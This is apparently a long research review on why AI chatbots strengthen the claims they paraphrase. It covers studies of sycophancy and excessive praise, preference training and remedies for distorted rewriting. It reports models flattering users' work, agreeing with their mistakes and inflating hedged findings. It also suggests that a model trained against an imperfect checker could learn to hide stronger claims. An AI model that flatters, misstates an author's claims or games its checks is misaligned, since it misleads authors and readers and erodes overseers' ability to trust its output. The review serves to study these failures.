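If authors believe that bold wording helps their papers, published papers should contain more of it. Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth (2025), in *Shifting norms in scholarly publications*, counted 139 promotional terms, such as "novel", "robust" and "unique", in about 17 million abstracts from 2000 to 2024, and divided each count by the abstract's length. The rate rose steadily in all 23 fields, and the rise accelerated from 2023.

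They also found 300 words that were far more common in AI-written abstracts than in human ones, including "delve", "underscores" and "meticulous". These words became much more frequent after chatbots arrived, especially in computer science and engineering.

Two trends can accelerate together without one causing the other. Promotional language was already increasing before ChatGPT, so some of the later growth would have happened anyway. Researchers who like to promote their work may also be quicker to adopt chatbots, and scientists who read a lot of AI prose may pick up its vocabulary without using a model themselves. The two counts may also overlap, since "groundbreaking" is promotional and among the ten words most typical of AI.

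Comparing fields gives a little evidence about the cause. If promotional language accelerated most in the fields where AI vocabulary did, a general rise in competition between scientists would be a weaker explanation. But computer science could have both more chatbot users and fiercer competition. To separate the two, researchers would need the drafts that authors gave to the models, which published abstracts don't include. Models could plausibly have added the promotional language themselves, since they added many adjectives when they revised the student essays. But a count of promotional terms doesn't measure how often models removed a "may" or a "suggests", which can change a claim more than an extra adjective does.

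It is also unclear whether promotion works on human referees. *Examining the Cognitive Gap Between Authors and Peer Reviewers* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) studied 15,328 papers that *Nature Communications* published between 2016 and 2021, together with their reviews. The researchers used a language model to find the sentences in each introduction that promoted the paper's contributions, and estimated the paper's actual novelty from its references. Stronger promotion was linked to more favourable comments on novelty among highly novel papers, but to disagreement between reviewers among moderately novel ones.

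This is what we would expect if referees check an author's claims against the paper. Strong wording helps when the paper justifies it, and divides referees when the case is debatable. But the sample includes only papers the journal accepted, so it leaves out any that were rejected because their boasting annoyed the referees.

The introductions were also the published versions, which authors may have revised after review. An impressed referee might have let a strong claim stand while a sceptical referee asked for a weaker claim, which would produce the same correlation even if promotion had no effect on anyone. Yang and Zhang looked for earlier versions of 50 papers and found that the content related to novelty was largely unchanged in more than 80 per cent of cases, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

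A randomised trial by Boutron's group provides better evidence about cause. Spin made cancer researchers think more highly of the treatment but consider the trial less rigorous. Embellishing a finding may therefore help an author with referees who care most about importance but hurt their chances with those who care most about method.

### Reasons other than vanity

An author may want a stronger version of her claims for practical reasons rather than out of vanity. Suppose the nap researcher expects an AI model to review her paper and has a cautious and an assertive account of what is new in it. If the average results from Li, Wang and colleagues apply to her, the assertive version will score about half a point higher. She might consider the cautious version more accurate, and even find the assertive one embarrassing, but submit it because she needs the publication.

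An author might also delete "may" to avoid a penalty rather than to impress anyone, because in those tests cautious claims about novelty lost more than assertive ones gained. The pressure to do this would grow once most papers had been through a model that strengthens claims, since a referee might then take an ordinary hedge as a sign of unusually weak results. Every author would then have a reason to strengthen her claims, even if none gained an advantage over the others.

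These incentives make an expert's choice of paraphrase harder to interpret. If she picks an inflated version for a journal submission, she may be guessing what a referee wants. A choice for her own notes would be better evidence of what she likes.

Embellishing an abstract takes little time or money. Li, Zhang and colleagues needed about five minutes and one dollar to optimise one for an AI reviewer. But the reward is much less certain when people make the decision. Readers showed no clear preference for AI-edited abstracts when these were unlabelled, and exaggerated press releases brought no clear gain in news coverage. The best evidence that bold wording is rewarded comes from experiments in which the only outcome was an AI reviewer's score. AAAI, a large AI conference, officially uses AI reviews, but only as one part of the first stage of review.

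## Sycophancy and preference training as explanations

Training may reward chatbots for bold wording. Developers train them partly on people's choices between pairs of answers, and if those people tended to choose the more confident answer, the chatbots will have learned to write confidently for everyone. Sycophancy is a different habit because it favours the user. Researchers often discuss the two together because they suspect that the same training causes both, but a model could have either without the other.

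### Where a flattering paraphrase fits

Ye and colleagues classify sycophantic behaviour along two dimensions. One is whether the model responds to the user's position, such as a factual claim or an opinion, or to the user as a person, including their abilities and feelings. The other is whether it does so explicitly or through framing, tone and omission. For example, a model that abandons a correct answer when the user objects is explicitly sycophantic about a position, and a model that calls the user brilliant is explicitly sycophantic about the person.

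Changing "suggests" to "establishes" in the nap researcher's paper doesn't fit this scheme well. The new verb is a stronger endorsement of her position than her own, and it also implies that she ran the kind of study that can establish something. The closest category is probably implicitly affirming a user's competence, which only one of the 70 reviewed papers covered. Forty-four covered models that explicitly give in to a user about something checkable, so most of what researchers know about sycophancy comes from disputes over facts, which have little in common with rewording a paragraph.

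Researchers might not call an inflated paraphrase sycophantic. Ye and colleagues asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74, but language that conveys deference averaged 0.21. The researchers generally counted behaviour towards the person as sycophantic only when it was explicit (1.15, against 0.14 for implicit behaviour). For behaviour towards positions, they rated explicit and implicit forms about the same (1.13 and 1.20).

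None of the 24 behaviours the experts rated was a paraphrase. But the ratings suggest that their judgement of a paraphrase containing "establishes" would depend on whether they saw the word as endorsing a claim or as complimenting its author. They would probably also disagree with one another, since the reliability of a single expert's ratings was 0.18, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

For the same reason, a company's assurance that its model has become less sycophantic is hard to apply to rewriting. Gemini was the most sycophantic model on SycEval, which tests whether models give in to factual objections, but the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which tests whether they validate people who ask for personal advice. A good score on one benchmark therefore doesn't guarantee a good score on another task, and neither benchmark includes paraphrasing.

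### Kinder comments on the user's own work

The best-known test of whether models favour their users' work comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They asked five AI assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, to comment on solutions to maths problems, short arguments and poems. They made each request once with no hint of the user's view, then again with an added sentence saying that the user had written the text, had not written it, really liked it or really disliked it. GPT-4 judged whether the comments were more positive with the added sentence than without it.

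The assistants were often more positive about a text when the user claimed to have written it or to like it, and more negative when the user disliked it. Claude 2 called an explanation of why the sun looks white from space "a strong scientific argument" when the user liked it, but said it rested on "a flawed premise" when the user disliked it. The researchers had generated the arguments with instructions to include a logical error, so politeness does little to excuse the praise.

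It is harder to tell how much of the effect comes from authorship, because the study's summary score combines claims of authorship with statements of liking, which invite agreement much more directly. The score also counts how often the comments became more positive, not by how much, so a model that added "nice work" to every comment could score as highly as one that overlooked serious errors.

One of the four tests in *Syco-bench*, a later benchmark, compares how models judge an idea when the user claims it and when it belongs to someone else. Models differed substantially on this test, as they did on the other three, which cover siding with the user against a friend, mirroring the user's position and going along with delusions. Scores on the four tests were only weakly related, so a model that agrees with its users' opinions may not judge their ideas especially favorably.

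In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), models scored identical work 0.29 to 0.57 points higher when a label attributed it to the model doing the scoring. The work's actual author made no significant difference to the scores. This bias favours the model, not the user, so it isn't sycophancy. But it is a good reason to hide authorship from an LLM judge that compares a draft with its paraphrase, as Belem and colleagues did.

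All these tests ask a model for its opinion of a text, which may not predict how it rewrites one. An experimenter could adapt the test of Sharma and colleagues just by replacing "comment on" with "rewrite" and comparing the commitments in the rewrites. The alternative to "I wrote this" should probably be "a colleague wrote this", because a user who volunteers "I did not write this" may seem to be disowning the text.

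Such a test would also cost little to run. Suppose a model strengthens 30 per cent of claims when they belong to a colleague and 35 per cent when they belong to the user. With about 1,400 rewrites in each condition, an experimenter would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Using the same sentences in both conditions should reduce the number needed.

### Praise for the work more than the person

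Comments on a text can be positive because the text is good, so a test of flattery needs some idea of how much praise the user deserved. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, built a measure that takes this into account. They scored the quality of each user's contribution, *V*, and the ability one would expect of that user, *E*, both from 0 to 1. The amount of praise that is warranted, *W*, rises with *V* − *E* along an S-shaped curve. If *P* is the amount of praise the model gave, then

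excess praise = max(0, *P* − *W*).

Suppose a five-year-old and an engineer both solve a simple sum, so that *V* = 1 for each. If *E* is 0.2 for the child and 0.95 for the engineer, the child has beaten expectations by 0.8 and the engineer by 0.05, so "Great work!" is reasonable praise for the child but excessive for the engineer. These numbers are invented, but the researchers use a similar pair of examples. The full measure calculates the excess separately for praise of the person, their effort and what they produced, then adds the three with different weights.

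Four models gave excessive praise in between 12 per cent (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 32 per cent (DeepSeek V4 Flash) of their responses. Most of this praise was for the user's output ("That's a strong argument") rather than the user's intelligence or effort. The models most often overpraised insight. For example, Claude called a therapist's shallow justification of a moral view "a strong, nuanced answer".

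An embellished paraphrase also flatters the work rather than the person. If models tend to describe ordinary contributions as unusually sophisticated when they comment on them, they might do the same when they rewrite them. This is an argument by analogy, but hidden flattery would be less plausible if models had mostly praised people's intelligence.

The rate of overpraise depended heavily on the subject. Claude overpraised 42 per cent of moral arguments but about 1 per cent of answers to economics questions and even fewer answers to chemistry questions. GPT-5.4 overpraised 54 per cent of the moral arguments and DeepSeek 68 per cent. A scientific draft resembles both kinds of subject, because its results can be checked but its importance is a matter of judgement. If the pattern carries over to rewriting, flattery should appear more in words like "striking" than in how strongly the findings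 are stated. Belem and colleagues found many changes in the strength of findings, which suggests that flattery is not the only cause.

The models may also not have been responding to the user at all. Vennemeyer and colleagues sorted GPT-5.4's exchanges into ten groups by how much praise the user deserved. Users in the top group deserved about 200 times as much praise as those in the bottom group but received only about four times as much. In moral and philosophical discussions, the models praised users at similar rates regardless of the users' expected ability. This looks more like a tendency to praise any input than an attempt to please a particular person.

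One result does suggest that models respond to what the user wants. Adding "What do you think?" to a message raised the rate of excessive praise for all four models, from 20 to 38 per cent for Qwen3 30B. The researchers suggest that the question may lead a model to assume the user wants reassurance. Someone who asks for a grammar check hasn't asked that question, so a paraphrase may flatter them less than feedback would.

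Judging excess is partly a matter of taste. Two schoolteachers, each with over 30 years' experience, labelled some of the responses without seeing the researchers' guidelines. Their agreement with the researchers averaged 0.45 on Cohen's κ, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement with each other was 0.58. Most people would recognise the clear cases, but the exact rates depend on who is judging.

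### Whether people like it

*Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) found that none of the sycophancy measures it reviewed tested how people perceive the behaviour, even though sycophancy is supposed to please them. Research on flattery by computers is much older than chatbots, though. Vennemeyer and colleagues cite a 1997 study by B. J. Fogg and Clifford Nass, along with a recent one, for the finding that a computer's praise affects people's mood, trust and evaluations even when they recognise it as insincere.

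The strongest recent evidence comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026). They first compared 11 models with human advice-givers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model over eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned them to a model that endorsed what they had done or one that disapproved.

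Across the experiments, participants rated the sycophantic responses 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. In the live chats and one of the two experiments with imagined conflicts, they also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were 13 per cent more inclined to return to it. They often described it as "objective" or "fair". In one experiment, the researchers told some participants that the advice came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Those told it came from an AI thought less of it, but flattery influenced them just as much.

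These results are weaker evidence about paraphrasing than they seem. Cheng and colleagues compared approving answers with disapproving ones and had no neutral condition, partly because people tended to read neutral answers as approving. Participants may have disliked the criticism more than they enjoyed the flattery. A faithful paraphrase doesn't criticise its author, so the nap researcher wouldn't have that reason to dislike one.

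*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) helps to separate the two reactions because it includes an ordinary chatbot, GPT-5.4 mini with no special instructions. It compares this version with three others whose instructions made them objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. In one study, 200 people discussed policy questions with one of the four versions. In the other, 198 people drafted two emails and got feedback from the chatbot before revising them.

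People found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. But neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the ordinary one on respect, trust or satisfaction. Each study had only about 50 people per version, so it could have missed a modest preference for extra flattery. The ordinary version was also fairly sycophantic. On one set of questions it agreed with the user's stated view 72 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for the objective version and 90 per cent for the strongly sycophantic one.

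The two papers suggest that people penalise a chatbot for contradicting them but reward it only a little for flattering them more than usual. This could matter when an expert asks for feedback on a weak argument, but it gives much less reason to expect her to choose "establishes" over "suggests" when both versions support her.

### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Preference training adjusts a model towards the kind of output that people, or a model imitating them, chose over others. Typically, raters see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which learns to give higher scores to the kind of answer that raters pick. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

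A small invented example shows how this could teach a model to embellish, even if raters care about accuracy. Suppose raters compare a faithful and an embellished paraphrase of the nap sentence. A standard way to model such choices is the logistic rule, in which an option with an advantage of *a* wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*)).

An advantage of zero gives an even chance. Say the embellished version has an advantage of 0.6 if the rater doesn't notice the distortion, because it sounds clearer and more impressive, and −1.4 if the rater does notice. It then wins 64.6 per cent of the time with raters who miss the distortion and 19.8 per cent of the time with those who catch it. If 15 per cent of raters catch it, the embellished version wins

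0.85 × 0.646 + 0.15 × 0.198 ≈ 0.58,

or 58 per cent of comparisons. The raters who notice the distortion reject it four times out of five, but there are too few of them. The advantage disappears once about a third of raters notice, since (0.646 − 0.5) / (0.646 − 0.198) ≈ 0.33.

Training can turn this slight preference into a strong tendency. A reward model that reproduced the 58 per cent preference would score the embellished version higher by ln(0.58/0.42), or about 0.32. One common form of training multiplies the odds that the chatbot produces the higher-scoring version by e^(*r*/*β*), where *r* is the score advantage and *β* sets how strongly training keeps the chatbot close to its earlier behaviour. The last column of the table assumes that *β* is 0.2 and that the chatbot embellished half its paraphrases before training.

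| Raters who notice | Comparisons the embellished version wins | Paraphrases embellished after training |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 62% | 93% |
| 15% | 58% | 83% |
| about a third | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 42% | 17% |

Real training is more complicated, because a reward model scores many qualities at once and may itself detect the distortion. But some implications of the example don't depend on its exact numbers. Expert raters could reverse the result, since a statistician is more likely than a casual reader to notice that "correlated with" has become "reduces". Training should also favour embellishments that are hard to notice. If half the raters spot "groundbreaking" but only one in twenty spots a missing "may", the chatbot will learn to avoid the adjective and drop the hedge.

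That prediction doesn't fit all the evidence. ChatGPT used "groundbreaking" so often that the press team at *Science* had to forbid it, so raters may have noticed the embellishment without minding it or voting against it.

The inflation in the example also doesn't depend on who wrote the original. Even if none of the raters knew the nap researcher, the chatbot would still learn to inflate her claims along with everyone else's. Preference training could therefore produce the confident common style that explains many of the changes models make, without the models flattering anyone in particular. Evidence that training causes inflation would not show that the inflation is sycophantic.

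### What raters and reward models favour

Sharma and colleagues looked for such preferences in 15,000 pairs of answers from a set of human choices that Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. The researchers then used the logistic rule to estimate how much each feature helped an answer get chosen.

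Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of a win. Truthfulness also helped, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. That is a little less than the 8 points in the invented example, so it could still matter after training. But this finding concerns agreement with the user in conversation, and a paraphrase that inflates a claim goes beyond agreement.

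A second experiment tested what happens when raters struggle to spot an error. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote or generated different replies to a user who held each one. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user above a brief correction 95 per cent of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45 per cent of the time.

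Human raters also preferred the explained corrections overall, but they too became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. We would expect this from the invented example if raters miss more of the harder errors. The raters had no internet access, and they had no personal reason to want agreement because the misconceptions were not their own. The researchers had selected each sycophantic reply as the best of 4,096 attempts, so an ordinary chatbot's flattery would probably be easier to resist.

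The training had mixed effects. As Claude 2 was trained against its reward model, its feedback became more sycophantic and it repeated more of the user's mistakes. But the model was already sycophantic before this stage, which suggests that earlier stages contributed. Sampling several answers and keeping the one the reward model scored highest, instead of training against it, reduced some kinds of sycophancy.

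According to Belem and colleagues' summary, Zhou and colleagues (2024) compared how language models at different stages of training answered questions. They found that a preference for expressions that strengthen certainty emerged after training on human feedback, and that reward models and human preference data penalised expressions of uncertainty.

This is more relevant, but a hedge in an answer means something different from a hedge in a paraphrase. "I think it's Canberra" tells the user that the chatbot is unsure, and a rater may reasonably prefer a chatbot that knows the answer. In a paraphrase, "may" expresses the author's uncertainty. A rater who understood this would have no reason to mark it down, but a reward model that had learned to penalise "may" in answers might also penalise it in paraphrases. Researchers could test this by giving a reward model pairs of paraphrases that differ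 only in the hedge and comparing the scores.

Specialists mostly blame preference training for sycophancy in general. In the survey by Ye and colleagues, 89 per cent agreed that this training is the primary cause, and 75 per cent agreed that users prefer sycophantic responses. This is some evidence, but 47 of the 106 respondents had written papers in the review, and the field's shared view may rest on the same few experiments. The question also didn't mention rewriting.

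In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after acknowledging that the model had become sycophantic. Ye and colleagues quote a description of its outputs as "overly flattering or agreeable". A single update can evidently change how much a chatbot flatters people, which suggests that the behaviour comes partly from developers' later adjustments and not only from the text the model first learned from. However, the incident concerned praise and agreement in conversation. Showing whether rewriting changed too would have required comparing paraphrases from before and after the update.

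### Other sources of extra certainty

A model may also inflate claims because it was trained on a great deal of confident prose during pretraining, the stage before preference training in which it learns to predict text. Belem and colleagues suggest that models may pick up the conventions of each genre at this stage and apply them regardless of the source's content. Science journalism tends to remove hedges, while radiology reports have established ways of expressing degrees of doubt. This explanation fits their finding that models changed certainty more often in news versions than in plain paraphrases, and less often in X-ray reports than in scientific findings.

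Genre can't be the whole explanation. Academic writing conventionally hedges, so a model that had learned its conventions should keep the hedges when it paraphrases a paper. Yet the models in the study often strengthened claims when the prompt didn't ask for journalism. They also changed certainty in news versions much more often than human journalists had, although the journalists worked under different conditions.

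Compression is a simpler possible explanation. Cutting "may" shortens a sentence, so a model that writes concisely could make claims sound more certain as a side effect. Belem and colleagues controlled for length statistically and also compared rewrites of matched length. Differences in length did not fully explain the inflated certainty, but they may explain part of it.

A model might also drop a hedge because it already treats the claim as true. If its training data included the claim that naps reduce errors, it might drop the "may" from "naps may reduce errors." To test this, Belem and colleagues asked the models about each scientific finding and combined each model's answers into a score for how strongly it supported or opposed the finding. They compared these scores with the direction and size of the changes in certainty. The hypothesis predicts a positive correlation, but Kendall's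 τ was about −0.1, which they regard as no meaningful correlation.

This makes belief an unlikely main cause, but it doesn't rule out a small role. Measurement error in the stated beliefs or the certainty ratings would push the correlation towards zero. Belief may also matter more for contested opinions than for scientific findings, since Tsirtsis and colleagues found a moderate correlation between models' own statements on political topics and how the models shifted users' posts.

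Familiar wording could affect paraphrases even if belief does not. Belem and colleagues suggest that models may replace a scientific finding's hedged wording with a more certain phrase they have seen in similar texts. Models would have less opportunity to do this with an observation about one patient's lungs, which could explain why they changed X-ray sentences less. But X-ray reports also differ from scientific findings in vocabulary, length and number of hedges, so the comparison can't show whether familiarity caused the difference.

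Belem and colleagues removed the randomness from the models' word choice to rule it out as a cause of distortion. Distortion rose by 9 to 20 per cent, and most of the extra changes increased certainty. The models therefore seem to choose the more confident wording by default, though randomness sometimes leads them to another. Either pretraining or preference training could have produced that default.

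None of these studies shows that training on human preferences causes inflated paraphrases, and Belem and colleagues say so about their own. Their main experiments used only models already trained to follow instructions, so they can't show how the models behaved before that training. Such training also doesn't always lead to inflation, since Llama 3.3 showed no bias towards certainty when it rewrote single sentences.

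A direct test would give one open model the same paraphrasing task at every stage of its training. A model that has not yet learned to follow instructions may not respond properly to "paraphrase this", so the experimenter would have to show it a few examples of faithful paraphrases and use the same examples at the later stages. If the model inflates claims from the start, pretraining is the more likely source. If inflation appears or grows sharply only after preference training, the raters' choices are a better explanation.

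## Attempts to keep rewriting faithful

Belem and colleagues tested whether telling models to preserve an author's claims makes rewrites more faithful. They added three instructions, one after another, to the prompts they had used for scientific findings: "Preserve semantics of the original text", "Do not hallucinate" and "Preserve the degree of certainty in the original text". With all three, the share of rewrites that changed certainty fell from 50.6 to 40.1 per cent for paraphrases and from 64.3 to 41.9 per cent for news versions, averaged over the five models.

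The instruction about certainty reduced inflated certainty the most. The models made 26.7 per cent of paraphrases more certain with the original prompt, 24.6 per cent with the two general instructions, and 19.4 per cent once the prompt mentioned certainty. General requests can have the opposite effect, as Peters and Chin-Yee found when they told models to avoid inaccuracies. An author is therefore better off naming the feature she wants to keep.

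### Balanced errors are still errors

With all three instructions, the models strengthened 19.4 per cent of the paraphrases and weakened 20.7 per cent. The bias towards certainty had gone, but about two in five paraphrases were still stronger or weaker than their source. This would help someone who reads hundreds of AI paraphrases and wants a fair overall impression of a field. It does little for an author whose paper is overstated, because understating someone else's paper doesn't correct the
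paraphrase of hers.

If an abstract makes five claims and each has an independent 40 per cent chance of changing, the chance that all five stay unchanged is 0.6⁵, or about 8 per cent, regardless of the direction of the errors. With a 20 per cent chance of change per claim, which is closer to the rate Belem and colleagues found for whole abstracts, the chance that all five stay unchanged is about a third.

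The 40 per cent figure probably overstates the problem somewhat. Correcting for the LLM judge's errors in the same way as before gives a true rate of about 33 per cent.

The paraphrasing prompt also still told the models to avoid copying phrases from the source. An author can drop that restriction and let the model keep her hedges word for word. This might work much better, but Belem and colleagues didn't try it. Their news prompt had no such restriction, and the instructions cut its distortion rate by about twice as many points as they did for the paraphrasing prompt, but the news rate was higher to begin with.

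### Warning the writer

Röttger and colleagues tried warning people instead of instructing the model. They repeated their main study, in which most writers had preferred the AI's paragraph to their own, with 669 new writers. Three groups had to acknowledge a pop-up message before they edited the AI paragraph and again before they chose between the two versions. One group read that AI tends to make writing clearer and more relevant, another read that it tends to make people's political opinions seem more extreme and less open to change, and the third read about all four effects. A control group saw no message.

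In the control group, writers edited 23.1 per cent of the AI paragraphs and preferred the AI version 57.8 per cent of the time. None of the messages changed either figure significantly. Each message went to between 154 and 185 writers, who made three choices each. The study could therefore have missed a drop of several percentage points, but it would have detected a warning that put off a large share of writers.

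The researchers conclude that writers probably don't accept these distortions out of ignorance. That goes a little too far, because knowing that AI tends to make people sound extreme doesn't help a writer find the sentence where it has done so. The pop-ups resembled the general notices that chatbots can make mistakes, which are easy to acknowledge and forget. The result is good evidence against relying on general warnings, but it doesn't show that writers would accept a distortion if someone pointed it out.

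### Choosing among several drafts

Röttger and colleagues next tried to reduce the polarising effect by changing what the model produced, because writers particularly disliked seeming more extreme. Each of 769 writers received three AI paragraphs on different propositions: one produced as usual, one produced with a longer prompt, and one that a program had selected from several drafts. A further 2,543 readers rated the paragraphs. The models worked only from the writers' bullet points, where the effect had been strongest, so the experiment did not test paraphrasing of finished text.

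The longer prompt added 113 words stating that AI makes writers seem more extreme and that most writers dislike this, and instructing the model to preserve the writer's stance. Without the added words, writers seemed 7.4 points more extreme than in their own paragraphs, compared with 6.2 points with them. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), so the addition may have had a small effect or none. It may have done so little because a model can keep someone's position and still argue for it more forcefully.

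Selection worked better. The AI model wrote ten candidate paragraphs, and a reward model trained on the earlier readers' ratings predicted where readers would place each one, from 0 (against the proposition) to 100 (in favour). A second reward model used the bullet points to predict where readers would place the writer's own paragraph. If *a* is the prediction for a candidate and *w* the prediction for the writer, the candidate's excess extremity is

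*e* = |*a* − 50| − |*w* − 50|.

The program chose the candidate with the smallest penalty, which was 0.688 times the size of *e* if the candidate was more extreme than the writer and 0.448 times if it was more moderate. The weights reflect how many writers in the main study had objected to each kind of change.

Suppose the bullet points predict a position of 70, which is 20 points from the middle.

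| Candidate's predicted position | Excess extremity | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 85 | +15 | 10.3 |
| 74 | +4 | 2.8 |
| 65 | −5 | 2.2 |

The program would pick the candidate at 65, although the one at 74 is closer to the writer's position. It was designed to tolerate more understatement than overstatement. The formula also doesn't account for which side a paragraph is on, so a candidate at 30 would get no penalty, but a model working from the writer's own reasons is unlikely to produce such a candidate.

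Selection reduced the polarising shift by 54.6 per cent, from 7.4 to 3.4 points. But writers preferred the AI version to their own in 48.8 per cent of cases, down from 58.9 per cent.

As with the prompts about certainty, a better average doesn't guarantee that each text is faithful. On new data, the reward models' predictions were off by an average of 6.2 points for paragraphs and 9.3 points for bullet points, about as much as the shift the program was trying to remove. These errors can cancel out across hundreds of writers and still leave an individual writer with a paragraph that is much too strong or too weak.

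### Does a faithful version have to be less appealing?

Selection also removed changes that writers liked. AI assistance still made writers seem more confident, clearer and more knowledgeable, but these gains shrank by 27.3, 26.9 and 16.7 per cent respectively. Röttger and colleagues think this probably explains why fewer writers preferred the AI version.

In general, the more closely a quality was correlated with extremity, the more of it selection removed as a side effect. Readers who found a writer extreme also tended to find the writer more confident, clearer (a correlation of 0.52) and more knowledgeable (0.28). If forceful paragraphs strike readers as both clearer and more extreme, a program that avoids extreme paragraphs will tend to pick less forceful ones and lose some clarity. The researchers call such qualities entangled. They warn that developers will have little incentive to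 make writing assistants less distorting if users like the result less.

The loss of clarity looks like a limit of the method. Ratings of clarity and extremity had a correlation of 0.52, which means they share only about 27 per cent of their variance, so there should be many clear paragraphs that aren't extreme. But the program's penalty didn't include clarity, so it could choose the less clear of two equally moderate candidates. A program that scored both qualities, or had more than ten candidates to choose from, might keep most of the clarity. Giving the model the writer's full paragraph would also let the program compare the two texts directly, instead of estimating from bullet points how the writer would have sounded.

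How confident the author seems is harder to separate from the distortion. If a paraphrase makes a finding sound more certain than the author did, correcting it means removing the extra certainty, which will make the author seem less confident to some readers. But fluent grammar and a logical order can also make a writer seem confident, and a faithful paraphrase can keep both. The faithful version of the nap sentence reads as smoothly as the embellished one.

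The study can't show how much appeal would remain, because writers compared each AI paragraph only with their own and never chose between the selected and ordinary AI paragraphs. Even after selection, they preferred the AI version in nearly half of cases, so a less distorting assistant could still have many willing users.

### Training a model not to shift certainty

Belem and colleagues propose several stronger remedies but don't test them. A prompt could include examples of faithful rewrites, or a program could compare several candidate rewrites with the source and reject any that express a different degree of certainty. Developers could also train a model on faithful rewrites, or penalise it in training for changing the source's degree of certainty.

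Checking several candidate rewrites will help less than a simple calculation suggests. If 40 per cent of rewrites are distorted and the errors are independent, the chance that five candidates are all distorted is 0.4⁵, or about 1 per cent. But real errors won't be independent, because a model that changes "may reduce" to "reduces" in one rewrite will probably do so in the next. The checker also has to identify the faithful candidate, which the researchers' own judge often failed to do.

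A penalty for shifts in certainty might make embellished paraphrases less common. In the invented example of preference training, raters' slight preference gave the embellished paraphrase a reward advantage of 0.32, and training raised its share from 50 to 83 per cent. If developers subtracted 1 from the reward whenever a checker found a shift in certainty, the advantage would become −0.68 and the share would fall to about 3 per cent. A penalty of 0.32 would only return the share to its original 50 per cent.

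The penalty would have to cover both overstatement and understatement, or the model could avoid it by adding "may" to every claim. It would also have to apply to each rewrite separately, because overstated and understated claims could cancel out in an average.

Training would also reward whatever the checker missed. A model trained against one of the judges in Kaliutau's audit, without the checklist, could learn to hide a stronger claim among harmless rewording. It could still call the result "striking", because the penalty covers only certainty.

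### Showing the author each change

A chatbot usually returns a complete new draft, so the author has to find the changes. In *Beyond the Chat*, Laban, Vig and colleagues (2023) surveyed 64 professionals in the United States and found that 17 per cent copied the chatbot's version whole. Most merged parts of it into their own draft by hand.

InkSync is an editor built to make a language model's changes visible. For each edit, the model has to give the exact words to be replaced and their replacement. The editor marks insertions and deletions in colour, and the author accepts or dismisses each edit. Text outside an accepted edit stays the same, so the model can't quietly alter a sentence elsewhere. The model also labels edits that add new information, which the author can check with suggested web searches. An auditor can later review everything the model contributed.

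To test the labels, the researchers had 35 people use the system to tailor travel emails, and secretly told the model to include subtle factual errors in about half its suggestions. Participants kept out 43.5 per cent of the inaccurate edits when they had labels and searches, compared with 23.4 per cent without them. When a participant then audited the finished email, the two stages together caught 73 per cent.

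The improvement is large, but participants still accepted more than half of the errors while editing, even with a warning on screen. Time was probably one reason. A check took 44 seconds on average, so checking all six or so suggestions would have taken about four and a half minutes of a six-minute task. Participants checked about two. An author with a whole manuscript may have more time but will also have many more edits to check.

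InkSync's specific warnings seem to have worked better than the general pop-ups that Röttger and colleagues tried, but the two tests differed in other ways too, including whether writers could look up the answer. A web search can show whether a museum has closed, but not whether a paragraph makes its writer sound too extreme.

InkSync would have the same problem with hedges. It would show the author that the model had deleted "may", but it probably wouldn't label the edit, because deleting a word adds no new information. A web search might find other studies that support the stronger claim, but that wouldn't show whether the author's own study does. A better label for expert writing would mark any edit to a hedge, a causal verb or a description of the sample, and a simple list of words could catch many of these edits. The experiment tested only factual errors, so we don't know how many authors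 would restore a deleted "may" if InkSync highlighted the deletion.

Visible edits don't seem to put people off. In an earlier experiment by Laban and colleagues, participants ranked a chatbot that proposed edits inside the document above one that replied with plain text. Tools for checking edits may therefore avoid the loss of appeal that came with selecting less extreme paragraphs.

### What journals and Wikipedia require

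Publishers' rules on AI mostly concern disclosure and responsibility. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE, 2026) expanded its guidance on AI in January. According to ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*, authors should disclose how they used AI and "carefully review and edit" the output, because it can be "incorrect, incomplete, or biased". The guidance does not include checking whether AI changed how strongly a claim is stated.

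Other rules separate light editing from heavier rewriting. An August 2026 summary, *Springer Nature journal policies*, classes using a model to "polish or refine the language" as low risk. It calls for more caution with "extensive copy editing or writing support", which it groups with uses that may influence "interpretation, framing, emphasis, or evaluative judgement". The publisher's *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers* adds that authors should declare AI-assisted copy editing. The STM Association, a publishers' trade body, draws a similar line in its *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation* (2025). It separates improvements to language from using AI to "significantly expand on or rewrite text", which it counts as drafting, and leaves each publisher to decide what to allow.

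The amount of editing, like the number of shared words, is a poor guide to whether a claim has changed. Deleting "may" from a title strengthens the claim, but an author could easily regard such a small edit as polishing. A thorough rewrite would fall into the more cautious category even if it kept every claim intact. Springer Nature limits the low-risk category to uses that add no "new intellectual content", and an editor could argue that a stronger claim breaks that rule, but the author would have to notice the change first.

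*Wiley AI Guidelines* (2025) come closer to addressing the problem by requiring authors to verify that "all claims, citations, and analyses align with their expertise and research". An author who followed this literally would check whether her study could show that "naps reduce errors".

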